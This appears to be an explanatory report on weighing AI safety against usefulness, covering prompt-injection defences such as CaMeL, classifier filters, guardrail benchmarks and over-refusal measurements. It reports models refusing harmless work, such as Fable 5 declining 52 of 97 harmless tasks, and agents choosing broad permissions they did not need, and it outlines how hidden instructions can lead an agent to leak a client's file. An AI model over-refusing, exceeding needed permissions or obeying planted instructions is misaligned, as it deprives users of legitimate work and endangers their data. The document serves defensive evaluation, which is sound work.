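# Comparing the Risks of AI Systems That Differ in Capability and Benefit

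## The decision when the safer AI system does less

People who build, buy or regulate AI often have to choose between systems that differ in both risk and usefulness. The choice is hard when the safer system does less, which is common because many of the abilities that make an AI system dangerous also make it useful.

An office that wants help with its correspondence and accounts, for example, might be choosing between two versions of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. One version can read the office's mail and files, send email and run code, while the other can only read the mail and files. The read-only agent can find an overdue invoice and suggest wording for a reminder, but staff have to send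 the reminder and work out the figures that the full agent would have calculated with a short program.

The extra tools also let mistakes and attacks do more harm. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If the agent can send email, the hidden text might get it to forward a client's file to a stranger. The same text can lead the read-only agent to give the office a false summary, but that agent can't send email.

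Both versions have existed. For a long time Claude's Gmail connector could not send mail, but in August 2026 Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reported that it now could. In an intermediate version, Claude asks for approval before each email. This is the default, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, and on Team and Enterprise plans the account's owners decide whether staff may let Claude send without asking. For the office, sending email is most of the difference between the two agents, even though agents rarely take actions of this sort. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% looked irreversible, and the company's example was an email to a customer.

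### Why the safer option does less

A safer system usually does less because its developer has removed a skill, a filter blocks harmless requests along with harmful ones, or someone has limited its autonomy and permissions.

Removing a skill cleanly is hard. Anthropic has tried it with cybersecurity, where the same knowledge helps people find flaws to repair and flaws to exploit. While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities specifically. It deliberately left cyber tasks out of the training of a later model, but *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model still got much better at them by becoming more capable in general. The model came close to Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at the time, at finding vulnerabilities, but stayed far behind at turning them into working attacks.

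Developers can also try to erase knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Dangerous and harmless science share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so weakening a model's knowledge of one also weakens its knowledge of the other. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this effect concept bleeding. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead proposes keeping the hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a marker in front of each, because it finds that a model refuses more precisely when it retains more knowledge of the hazardous field.

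Filters make an AI system less useful when they block harmless requests. Anthropic guards its stronger models with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. In 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost every question about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company expected this to frustrate legitimate biologists but went ahead because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, known as a fallback, instead of being refused. How much usefulness is lost depends partly on a setting that Anthropic describes as a safety margin. A wider margin around the harmful requests gives more confidence that the filter will catch them, but it also blocks more harmless ones.

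A model's own refusals can have the same effect. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. That rate is now out of date, but the differences between tasks are more informative, because a security team could have learned very little from the average about what help it would lose. The models refused none of the requests about log analysis, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack.

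Cutting permissions removes some of a model's tools without changing the model itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that does this, meant to stop prompt injections from carrying private data out of a conversation. A user who turns it on loses Agent Mode and Deep Research, the feature for long research tasks, and ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, warns that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. It also ranks reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to one, though reading can still expose sensitive material an attacker wants. The office's read-only agent is therefore safer than the full one, but it still carries some risk.

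### What to count

In all these cases, people are choosing a *configuration*, which here means an AI model together with its safeguards, tools, permissions and access rules. The office is comparing two configurations that may well contain the same model. The definition includes access rules because they give different people different products. For example, Anthropic offers vetted security researchers a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions than everyone else gets.

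Leaving safeguards out of the comparison can be badly misleading. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered, dropping it from second place to 94th. The higher figure describes a system that the public could not use, so a buyer who weighed that figure against the risk of the safeguarded version would overestimate that version's usefulness.

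*Task value* is the worth of the work a system completes. It can be measured in tasks, hours, money or outcomes such as patients helped. *Usefulness loss* is the task value a person gives up by choosing the safer configuration over the more capable one. If the full agent saves the office 300 hours of work a year and the read-only agent saves 220, the usefulness loss is 80 hours a year, or $4,000 at $50 an hour.

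*Expected harm* is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then summed. Suppose the full agent brings, each year, one chance in a thousand of a data leak that would cost $2 million and a 5% chance of a misdirected email that would cost $10,000:

(0.001 × $2,000,000) + (0.05 × $10,000) = $2,000 + $500 = $2,500 a year

The read-only agent sends nothing. If its chance of a leak is one in five thousand, its expected harm is $400, and the office would avoid $2,100 of expected harm a year by choosing it.

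These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend numerical estimates of harm wherever modelling can support them, as is normal practice in nuclear safety and aviation. They also warn that for some AI risks the error bars are unacceptably wide, and that benefits look even harder to measure than risks. A calculation like the one above is most useful for showing which guess the answer depends on, in this case the chance of a leak. If that chance were three in a thousand for the full agent, its expected harm would be $6,500, and the value of the extra 80 hours would no longer outweigh it.

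### Four combinations, two of them hard

A new configuration can be safer or riskier than the one already in use, and more or less useful. That gives four combinations.

| Compared with the present option | More useful | Less useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Safer** | Take it | Weigh the loss against the risk avoided |
| **Riskier** | Weigh the gain against the risk added | Leave it |

Only the two "weigh" cells require an office to weigh safety against usefulness. Both involve the same choice from different starting points. An office in the top-right cell already runs the full agent and is considering read-only access, while an office in the bottom-left cell has the read-only agent and wants more access. Each faces a *trade-off case*, in which one option is safer and the other is more useful.

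In the other two cells, one option *dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If two options are equally useful, the safer one therefore dominates. Such ties are probably common with agents, because a narrow tool can often do a task as well as a broad one. For example, an agent asked about tomorrow's meetings can use a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including emails and files.

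Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated scenarios on this pattern. Each gave an agent three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that every tool could do the job alone. Six of the eleven models tested used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios, while three, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did so in less than 10%. Temporary faults such as a dropped connection increased the use of broad tools. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in 5 scenarios, but used one in 35 after trying two of the narrow tools. Real tools are rarely so interchangeable, so the experiment can't show how often a narrow tool is enough in practice. It does show that agents will take on risk without gaining any benefit, which an office would miss if it assumed that the two always trade off.

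The cell a choice belongs in can depend on which harms are on the list. Opus 5 costs the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and does more, and Anthropic found it the company's best-behaved model up to then. It is also much better at finding vulnerabilities in software. Someone worried about an assistant deceiving its user would put Opus 5 at the top left of the grid, but someone worried about attackers using it to find vulnerabilities might not.

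### The better option and the required option

When a choice is a real trade-off, deciding which option is better on balance, with all harms and benefits counted, is separate from deciding which option a rule may oblige someone to take. A *safer-alternatives requirement* obliges a developer or deployer to look for less risky options and either adopt one or justify not doing so. How much usefulness such a rule can require them to give up depends on its wording, and the option it requires may not be the better one on balance.

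On the invented figures, the office should keep the full agent, because the read-only version would avoid $2,100 of expected harm but cost $4,000 in lost work. The decision could change if a rule required the office to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft applied it to "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, so it probably would not have covered a mail assistant. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, read the phrase as not allowing cost to be considered. On that reading, the office would have to switch to the read-only agent, even though switching would leave it $1,900 worse off on balance. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the standard unworkable and preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which brought in reasonableness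 and a comparison of costs with benefits. Under a rule of that kind, the office could probably keep the full agent and give its figures as the reason.

If the office lost only 20 hours, worth $1,000, the read-only agent would be the better choice, but there might be no rule requiring it. OpenAI, for example, lets users decide whether to turn on Lockdown Mode and describes it as unnecessary for most people. Someone who handles medical records can therefore leave it off even if they would be better off using it.

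A rule that ignores cost can sometimes be reasonable. Caputo and colleagues contrast letting a company choose its own safeguards, as long as they bring the risk down to an acceptable level, with having a regulator order particular safeguards whatever they cost. The first approach lets the company look for cheap safeguards. The second may work better while the science is young, or where regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk fairly. They give protecting a model's files against theft as an example of a safeguard that may be worth ordering outright. Another reason for distrust is that the office gains the 80 hours, while its clients own much of the data that would leak. Product, chemical and workplace safety law each have their own tests for how large a sacrifice a rule may demand.

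### Who makes the comparison

The answer also depends on who is comparing, because nobody sees the whole of it.

The developer knows the model best, because it has the test results and can change the safeguards and measure what happens. It knows much less about its customers' work. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably group requests from customers' software into sessions, and an agent that looks unsupervised to Anthropic may have a person checking its output later. A developer also has products to sell, and Caputo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to cut corners, most of all on the top systems, which carry the most risk.

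The deployer, here the office, knows what the work is worth and how a leaked file would harm its clients. It often sets the agent's permissions too. In company-managed workspaces, OpenAI leaves administrators to choose which apps and actions people in Lockdown Mode may use. But the person who sets an agent's permissions may not be a security expert. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a conventional app has a developer who writes its access rules, while an agent may have only a user who types a request.

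Regulators and government testers can examine systems from different companies, sometimes with internal access. After Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old set and the new, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Governments are also better placed than companies to find out what criminals and terrorists can do. But they mostly can't see how much usefulness a particular office or laboratory loses. The new Fable 5 safeguards, for example, made the system less useful to programmers by flagging more harmless coding requests than the old ones had.

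A court usually reviews the decision after someone has suffered harm. It can order the parties to hand over documents and can hear experts, so it may have more information than anyone had at the start. It also knows the outcome, and has to judge a choice that people made without knowing it.

Any evaluator should first define the task and measure what each configuration would achieve and what harm it could do, then eliminate any configuration that another dominates and weigh the rest. The question of how much usefulness a rule may require comes last because it depends on the answers to all the others.

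## Defining the task and measuring what the safer option gives up

The first step in comparing two configurations is to describe the job without naming the technology. "Resolve a billing query correctly within a day" works well because a full agent, a weaker agent with someone checking its work, and a clerk with a spreadsheet could all do it. A description written around the most capable system rules out the alternatives before anyone has measured them.

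Suppose the office with the two mail agents gets 1,000 billing queries a year. The full agent looks up the account, works out the answer and emails it, and 900 clients get a correct answer within a day. The read-only agent drafts an answer for staff to check and send. Staff are sometimes away, so only 850 clients get a correct answer within a day, though both systems eventually reply to everyone. With these invented figures, the loss from choosing the read-only agent depends heavily on how the office words the job. It is 50 clients a year if the job is to answer correctly within a day, and zero if the job is only to reply.

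| Wording of the job | Full agent | Read-only agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Have an agent answer billing emails without staff" | 900 | 0 | 100% |
| "Resolve a billing query correctly within a day" | 900 | 850 | about 6% |
| "Reply to billing queries" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

The narrow wording makes working without staff part of the task, so the read-only agent fails by definition. Defendants in product liability cases argue similarly when they object that a safer design would be a different product. The broad wording is too loose, because late and wrong answers satisfy it. Using it, the office would conclude that it would lose nothing by giving up the full agent.

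The office can decide which conditions to keep in its draft by asking who would be worse off without each one. Clients don't care whether staff were involved. Staff time costs the office money, but that should be counted in the cost of the read-only option. "Within a day" should stay if late answers lead to late payments.

### Listing the options

The second step is to list the ways the office could do the job. Comparing only the full agent with no agent would leave out most of them.

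| Option | What the office would do | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted system | Let the agent read accounts and send replies | Nothing, since this is the baseline |
| Added safeguards | Run a filter over every message | Harmless messages that the filter blocks, and the cost of running it |
| Fallback | Pass blocked messages to a weaker model | The difference in quality between the two models |
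| Vetted access | Let only the bookkeepers use the full agent | Everyone else's use of it, and time spent on vetting |
| Narrower tool | Let the agent draft replies but not send them | Staff time and some speed |
| Human work | Have staff answer the queries | Most of the time the agent would save |
| Waiting | Adopt the agent later | The work it would have done in the meantime |

Human work belongs on the list even if nobody wants to go back to it. It has its own risks, since staff also send emails to the wrong people. The cost of waiting is easy to overlook. If the full agent saves 300 hours a year at $50 an hour, a six-month delay costs $7,500. The delay may still be worth it if safeguards are getting cheaper or better.

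There are also many options between letting an agent act and stopping it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six: pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll it back afterwards. An office could apply any of these to some actions and leave the rest alone.

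Such mixtures often work better than either extreme because the harm and the value tend to come from different actions. Suppose 50 of the office's 1,000 replies a year go to addresses it has never written to. If staff approve only those, they check 50 messages instead of 1,000. If a hidden instruction told the AI system to send a client's file to a stranger, staff would still almost always have to approve the message first.

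A better design can also remove the need to choose between extremes. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, describe an agent that compiles bibliographies and must take every entry from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. If the agent can run any code, it can easily sort and filter the results, but it can also write an invented entry into the file. If it has only a tool that fetches an entry and saves it in one step, it can't save an invented entry, but it has to look through the entries one by one to find the earliest. Their system, ELBA, lets the agent write programs, but checks each one before running it and rejects any that could save data from outside DBLP.

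The agent's own behaviour can be a mixture too. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which AI judges score an agent from 0 to 3 for both safety and helpfulness. One task asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. A small model guessed the new dose and scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Across the whole set, an agent that refuses outright typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while one that looks up what it needs and then acts typically scores 3 on both.

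Human approval works less well if people stop reading what they approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems and judged them the most tiring kind of control for users. It suggests approving low-risk actions automatically and asking only about high-risk ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends inserting flawed proposals that the system can't carry out, to see whether reviewers notice the mistakes. Without such checks, an office may count human approval as a safeguard even when reviewers are missing mistakes.

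### Measuring the loss

The third step is to run each configuration on the same tasks and record which tasks the safer one leaves unfinished or does worse, which harmless requests it refuses, and how much extra time or money it needs. Ideally only the safeguard changes between runs, because a different model or set of tools would also change the results.

Safety figures alone give little indication of how much useful work is lost. *CT0* (2026) tested an agent with different guards against prompt injection. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks, and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attempts. Two of the guards cut successful attacks to similar levels, 4 and 2, but the agent completed only 13 harmless tasks with the first, compared with 22 with the second.

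A count of completed tasks can still miss a drop in quality. When a document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, a model defended against prompt injection may drop the sentence instead of treating it as part of the text. The office's summary of a client's email, for example, could leave out the client's request to send future invoices elsewhere. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* measures how faithfully models keep such sentences. An undefended Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5%. Models with a defence called SecAlign scored 71% to 74%, and those with another, DefensiveTokens, 43% to 46%. Both defences scored at least 97% on security.

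Some safeguards appear to have little effect on usefulness. *CommandSans* deletes instructions aimed at AI systems from whatever an agent's tools return. On AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents under attack, it cut successful attacks from 34% to 3% without reducing usefulness. A buyer should still check for missing sentences, because the method deletes text.

### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of the same safeguard can differ widely, as they do for CaMeL, a design for protecting agents against prompt injection. CaMeL uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent opens any email or web page. The second reads the outside material but has no tools, and its output is never passed to the first. Hidden text can therefore spoil a summary, but it can't add a step that emails the summary to a stranger. CaMeL can also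 enforce policies, which are rules about what data a tool may use and who may receive it.

The drawback is that the agent has to plan before it reads the data. It struggles with a request such as "read this file and do what it says", because the steps depend on the file's contents. Policies cause further failures when they block something the user wants, such as paying a friend whose bank details are on a website.

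Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. AgentDojo has 97 harmless tasks, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace.

Later tests have mostly found larger losses. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, used 112 multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They switched the policies off, so this loss comes from planning in advance. Policies can reduce success further. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks with policies off and 18 with them on. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL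 completed 29 of the full set of 97 harmless tasks, while two other defences completed 59 each.

The LLMbda and SecureClaw tests come from researchers with competing designs, and it is easy to set up someone else's system badly. CaMeL, for example, must be given the format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues supplied that information, and one of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original design. Their result is therefore less likely to be due to a poor setup. It also suggests that the loss shrinks as models improve, which favours waiting.

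The loss also depends on how open-ended the work is. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent has to plan for pop-ups, failed clicks and pages it hasn't seen. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo, and the strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. An office that wants an agent to use its accounting software through the screen can expect a loss closer to that than to the original seven points.

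Some of the measured loss comes from an unequal comparison. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier papers gave defended agents no human help, while undefended agents acted as if a person had approved everything they did. Real agents often have to ask before they change anything, so Kolluri and colleagues compare how many tasks each agent completes with the same number of approvals. On AgentDojo, a basic defence that tracks where data came from needed up to a third fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks. A defended agent may save staff time compared with one that has to ask about every important action.

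The choice of attacks can make a safeguard look pointless. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, every model resisted all 105 attacks even without policies, so the policies seemed to reduce usefulness without improving security. They then simulated a worst case by forcing parts of the agent to obey any planted instruction they read. With Opus 4.7 and no policies, ELBA resisted 425 of 735 attacks and completed 523 tasks. With policies, it resisted all 735 attacks but completed only 351 tasks. The skill of a buyer's likely attackers determines which result matters more.

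Running costs are easier to measure. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on a typical task. Tokens are the chunks of text that models process, and providers usually charge by the token. The test used GPT-4o, an old model, and token prices have fallen a great deal since, so these ratios may matter less now.

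### Harmless requests refused

Over-refusal is when an AI system refuses harmless requests. Researchers can measure it on a sample of ordinary traffic or on harmless requests chosen because they resemble dangerous ones, and the two methods give very different rates. Campbell and colleagues found a rate of 12.2% on requests from people defending computer systems, which often look like an attacker's. Rates on general traffic are usually far lower because most people never ask for anything that resembles a dangerous request.

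Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on artificial examples based on written rules about allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested them on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation. A detector that uses very little computing reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a filter that uses more. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the new system in the background on live traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

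Cunningham and colleagues compare refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05%, but the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. In their table, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, which would make the fall to 0.05% about a third. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. None of these rates shows how many of the flagged requests were harmless, so they overstate over-refusal to the extent that the filters were right.

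A test can also provoke refusals that ordinary work would not. On a version of AgentDojo without attacks, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model recognised a setting built around prompt injection and became cautious, so they report its results with and without the refusals. A buyer who saw only the lower score might reject a system that would work well in an office.

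### Losses per call and per session

For long-running agents, a tiny refusal rate per call can become a large one per session. If a filter wrongly blocks a share *p* of calls, and the blocks are independent, the chance of at least one block in a session of *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that all of the 0.05% were mistaken blocks. If blocks were independent, a chat with five queries would have about a 0.25% chance of meeting at least one. An agent that makes 200 calls would have a 9.5% chance, and one that makes 1,000 calls would have a 39% chance. Real blocks tend to cluster in certain subjects, so an accountant's agent might never meet one while a biologist's meets one on most runs.

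When a safeguard blocks a request, the effect on the user depends on what happens next. The user may lose a few seconds if the agent can rephrase the request or pass it to a weaker model, but hours of work if the run stops at call 900 of 1,000. Evaluations of agents should therefore measure the share of whole jobs the agent finishes with the safeguard on.

Safeguards can judge single calls or whole runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to send an outside service material based on two messages. A detector estimates a 45% chance that the first message contains protected information and a 25% chance that the second does. A monitor that blocks anything over 50% would pass both. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one message is sensitive is 1 − (0.55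 × 0.75), or about 59%, so a monitor that combines risk over the run would block the action. Such a monitor catches more leaks, but it will also tend to stop more long, harmless jobs, and a test with only short tasks would miss most of that loss.

### Ability lost to safety training

Safety training can make a model less useful even on requests it doesn't refuse. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax or safety tax. In their 2025 paper "Safety Tax", Huang and colleagues found that safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning. Researchers usually measure the tax by giving a model the same ability test before and after safety training.

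The usefulness score has to leave safety out, or the comparison will count safety twice. Plaut found that ToolEmu's original helpfulness score mostly measured whether the agent had completed the task safely, so he removed the references to safety. He then trained four small open models on pairs of better and worse responses. Some learned from pairs chosen for safety, some from pairs chosen for helpfulness, and others from both, in sequence or together. He tested each model on tasks it had not been trained on.

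Models that gained more in safety lost more in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation between the training methods. Even training for both at once only moved the models along that line. None of the models learned to look up what they needed and then act, although the training data included examples of models doing so.

The loss may still be avoidable. GPT-5.1, which Plaut tested but did not train, scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety with one of the judges. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models he did train, scored 2.25 and 1.39 before that training. Plaut used one training method on models far behind the current ones, and he says the cause of the trade-off is still unknown. For a buyer, the result is mainly a reason to test the finished model, since a developer can train for both qualities and still lose one.

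### From a test score to task value

A benchmark usually counts every task equally, even when some are worth far more to an office than others. Suppose an office has 90 small tasks worth $5 each and 10 large ones worth $200 each, for a total of $2,450. If a safeguard makes the agent fail seven more of these tasks, its score on a benchmark of all 100 drops by 7 points. The office loses $35, or 1.4% of the value, if all seven are small, and $1,400, or 57%, if all seven are large. To estimate its own loss, the office should sort its work into types, measure the drop in performance on each, and weight the results by what each type is worth.

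It should then subtract whatever people would do instead. When the safer option fails at a task, the work often still gets done in some other way, and only the difference counts as a loss:

usefulness loss = value of the lost tasks − net value of the next-best substitute

In the billing example, the read-only agent resolved 50 fewer queries in time. If each is worth $20 and nobody else could have answered them in time, the loss is $1,000. If a part-time bookkeeper could have answered 40 of them in time for $12 each, those 40 would still yield $8 each, or $320 in all, and the loss would be $680. With a fallback such as Fable 5's, the substitute is the weaker model's answer, so counting each blocked question as a total loss would exaggerate the benefit lost to the safeguards.

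The substitute can also be more dangerous than the system it replaces. Staff who find the read-only agent too slow might paste clients' emails into a personal account with an unrestricted agent. Less usefulness is lost because the work gets done, but the safer option now brings some of the unrestricted agent's risk. If the personal accounts add $1,600 of expected harm a year, the read-only agent avoids only $500 instead of the $2,100 calculated earlier. The office might then do better with a middle option that staff are willing to use, such as an agent that sends routine replies and asks before writing to a new address. The office could learn what substitutes staff use by asking what they did the last time the agent refused or couldn't finish a task.

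## Separating clear winners from real trade-offs

An office that has scored its options for both harm and usefulness can often drop some of them before it decides how much safety is worth. It can drop any option that another one dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The remaining options form the *Pareto frontier*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Moving from one point on the frontier to another always means giving up some safety or some usefulness.

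An evaluator can find the frontier by plotting each option's safety against its usefulness and removing every option that another dominates. The next step is to check whether the gaps between the remaining options are larger than the noise in the test. The evaluator weighs safety against usefulness last, and only if more than one option remains.

### Eight configurations, two survivors

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The guardrail keeps a running summary of the session and predicts how the proposed action would change it. It then scores both the immediate danger and any risk that has built up over several steps, and allows, holds or blocks the action.

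The test used an agent running GPT-5.1 with simulated tools. It faced 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones, first without a guardrail and then with each of seven. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| Guardrail | Unsafe cases handled safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 | 47 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 |
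| PolicyGuard | 24 | 42 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard dominates the other six guardrails. With AgentDoG-1.5, TRACES or TS-Guard, the agent completed as many harmless tasks as with DreamGuard but handled fewer unsafe cases safely. With the other three, it did worse on both counts. The only remaining trade-off is between DreamGuard and no guardrail. With DreamGuard, the agent handled 26 more unsafe cases safely and completed two fewer harmless tasks.

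### Checking the gaps against the noise

With about 50 cases of each kind, luck could account for a small gap. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, built so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if researchers repeated the test many times. Treating the two configurations as separate samples and using Newcombe's method, a standard one for comparing two percentages, gives:

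| Effect of adding DreamGuard | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in unsafe cases handled safely | 54 points | 35 to 68 points |
| Loss in harmless tasks completed | 4 points | −7 to 15 points |

The safety gain is far too large to be luck. The usefulness loss could be zero, and DreamGuard could even have helped slightly.

Both configurations faced the same 52 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but it still couldn't show much. The strongest evidence of a loss would be if the configurations differed on only two tasks and the agent completed both only without the guardrail. Even that would be weak evidence, because if the guardrail had no effect, two differences would still go the same way half the time by chance.

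Lin and colleagues ran the experiment three times and got the same counts, 49 and 47, each time, so the loss is probably real for these tasks. But repeating a test on the same tasks can't show whether 52 different tasks would give the same gap, and an office with its own work needs to know that.

The lead over TS-Guard is also small, at three unsafe cases, with an interval from 12 points worse to 24 points better. Lin and colleagues report it as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but a single run could not reach significance on an exact two-sided test. Even if the guardrails disagreed on only those three cases, all three would favor the same one by chance a quarter of the time. If the researchers pooled the three runs, they counted each case three times. An office that found TS-Guard cheaper or easier to install should keep it on the list.

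### How small a loss counts as no loss

A test can miss a loss that exists. A test with five tasks would rarely detect a difference between two agents, so a developer could appear to show that a safeguard causes no loss by testing it on too few tasks.

Medicine has the same problem when a new treatment is safer or easier to take than the old one and its maker wants to show that it works about as well. The usual solution is to set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of effectiveness that will count as "no worse", before the trial starts. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the new treatment passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the treatments lies above −Δ, where Δ is the margin and a negative difference means the new treatment did worse.

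Suppose an office decides in advance to ignore a loss of up to 5 percentage points in harmless tasks completed. DreamGuard fails this test because its interval includes losses of up to 15 points. The 52 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of more than 5 points, so the result doesn't show that DreamGuard is worse. If both configurations really completed 92% of tasks, the office would need about 460 tasks for each to have an 80% chance of ruling out such a loss. It could use fewer tasks if it compared the results task by task.

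Even in a large trial, the result can fall close to the margin set for how much worse a new method may be. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors find before the next round or within two years of the last one. *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), from epocrates, reports that among 105,915 participants, the rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The margin was 20%, according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, so the AI-supported method passed because 1.18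 is below 1.20. It would have failed with a margin of 15%, which is why researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results.

A wide interval makes a trial harder to pass, but other weaknesses make it easier. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial unable to detect real differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. A test of agents has this weakness if the tasks are so easy that every configuration completes them, or if the judge can't tell a good answer from a mediocre one.

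The agency also says that a drug company may not ask for a wider margin because it expects its treatment to be safer. A modest loss of efficacy may be acceptable in return for better safety, but that decision should be made in the overall assessment, after the trial has demonstrated the safety advantage. An office that raised its margin from 5 points to 15 because DreamGuard is safer would be making the trade-off while claiming there wasn't one. The lender Upstart and its outside monitor faced a similar question when they disagreed over how much accuracy a fairer lending model could lose and still count as comparable.

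### When a mixture beats a third option

An option can survive every one-to-one comparison and still be a poor choice, because a mixture of two others beats it. Suppose the office adds to its list a full agent with a strict filter, again with invented figures:

| Option | Hours saved a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 300 | $2,500 |
| Full agent with strict filter | 240 | $1,600 |
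| Read-only agent | 220 | $400 |
| Half the work to each of the first and third | 260 | $1,450 |

The filtered agent is safer than the full agent and more useful than the read-only one, so neither dominates it. But if the office gives half its clients' work to the full agent and half to the read-only agent, it saves more hours and has less expected harm than with the filtered agent. Health economists call this extended dominance. On a graph of expected harm against hours saved, the filtered agent lies above the straight line between the other two.

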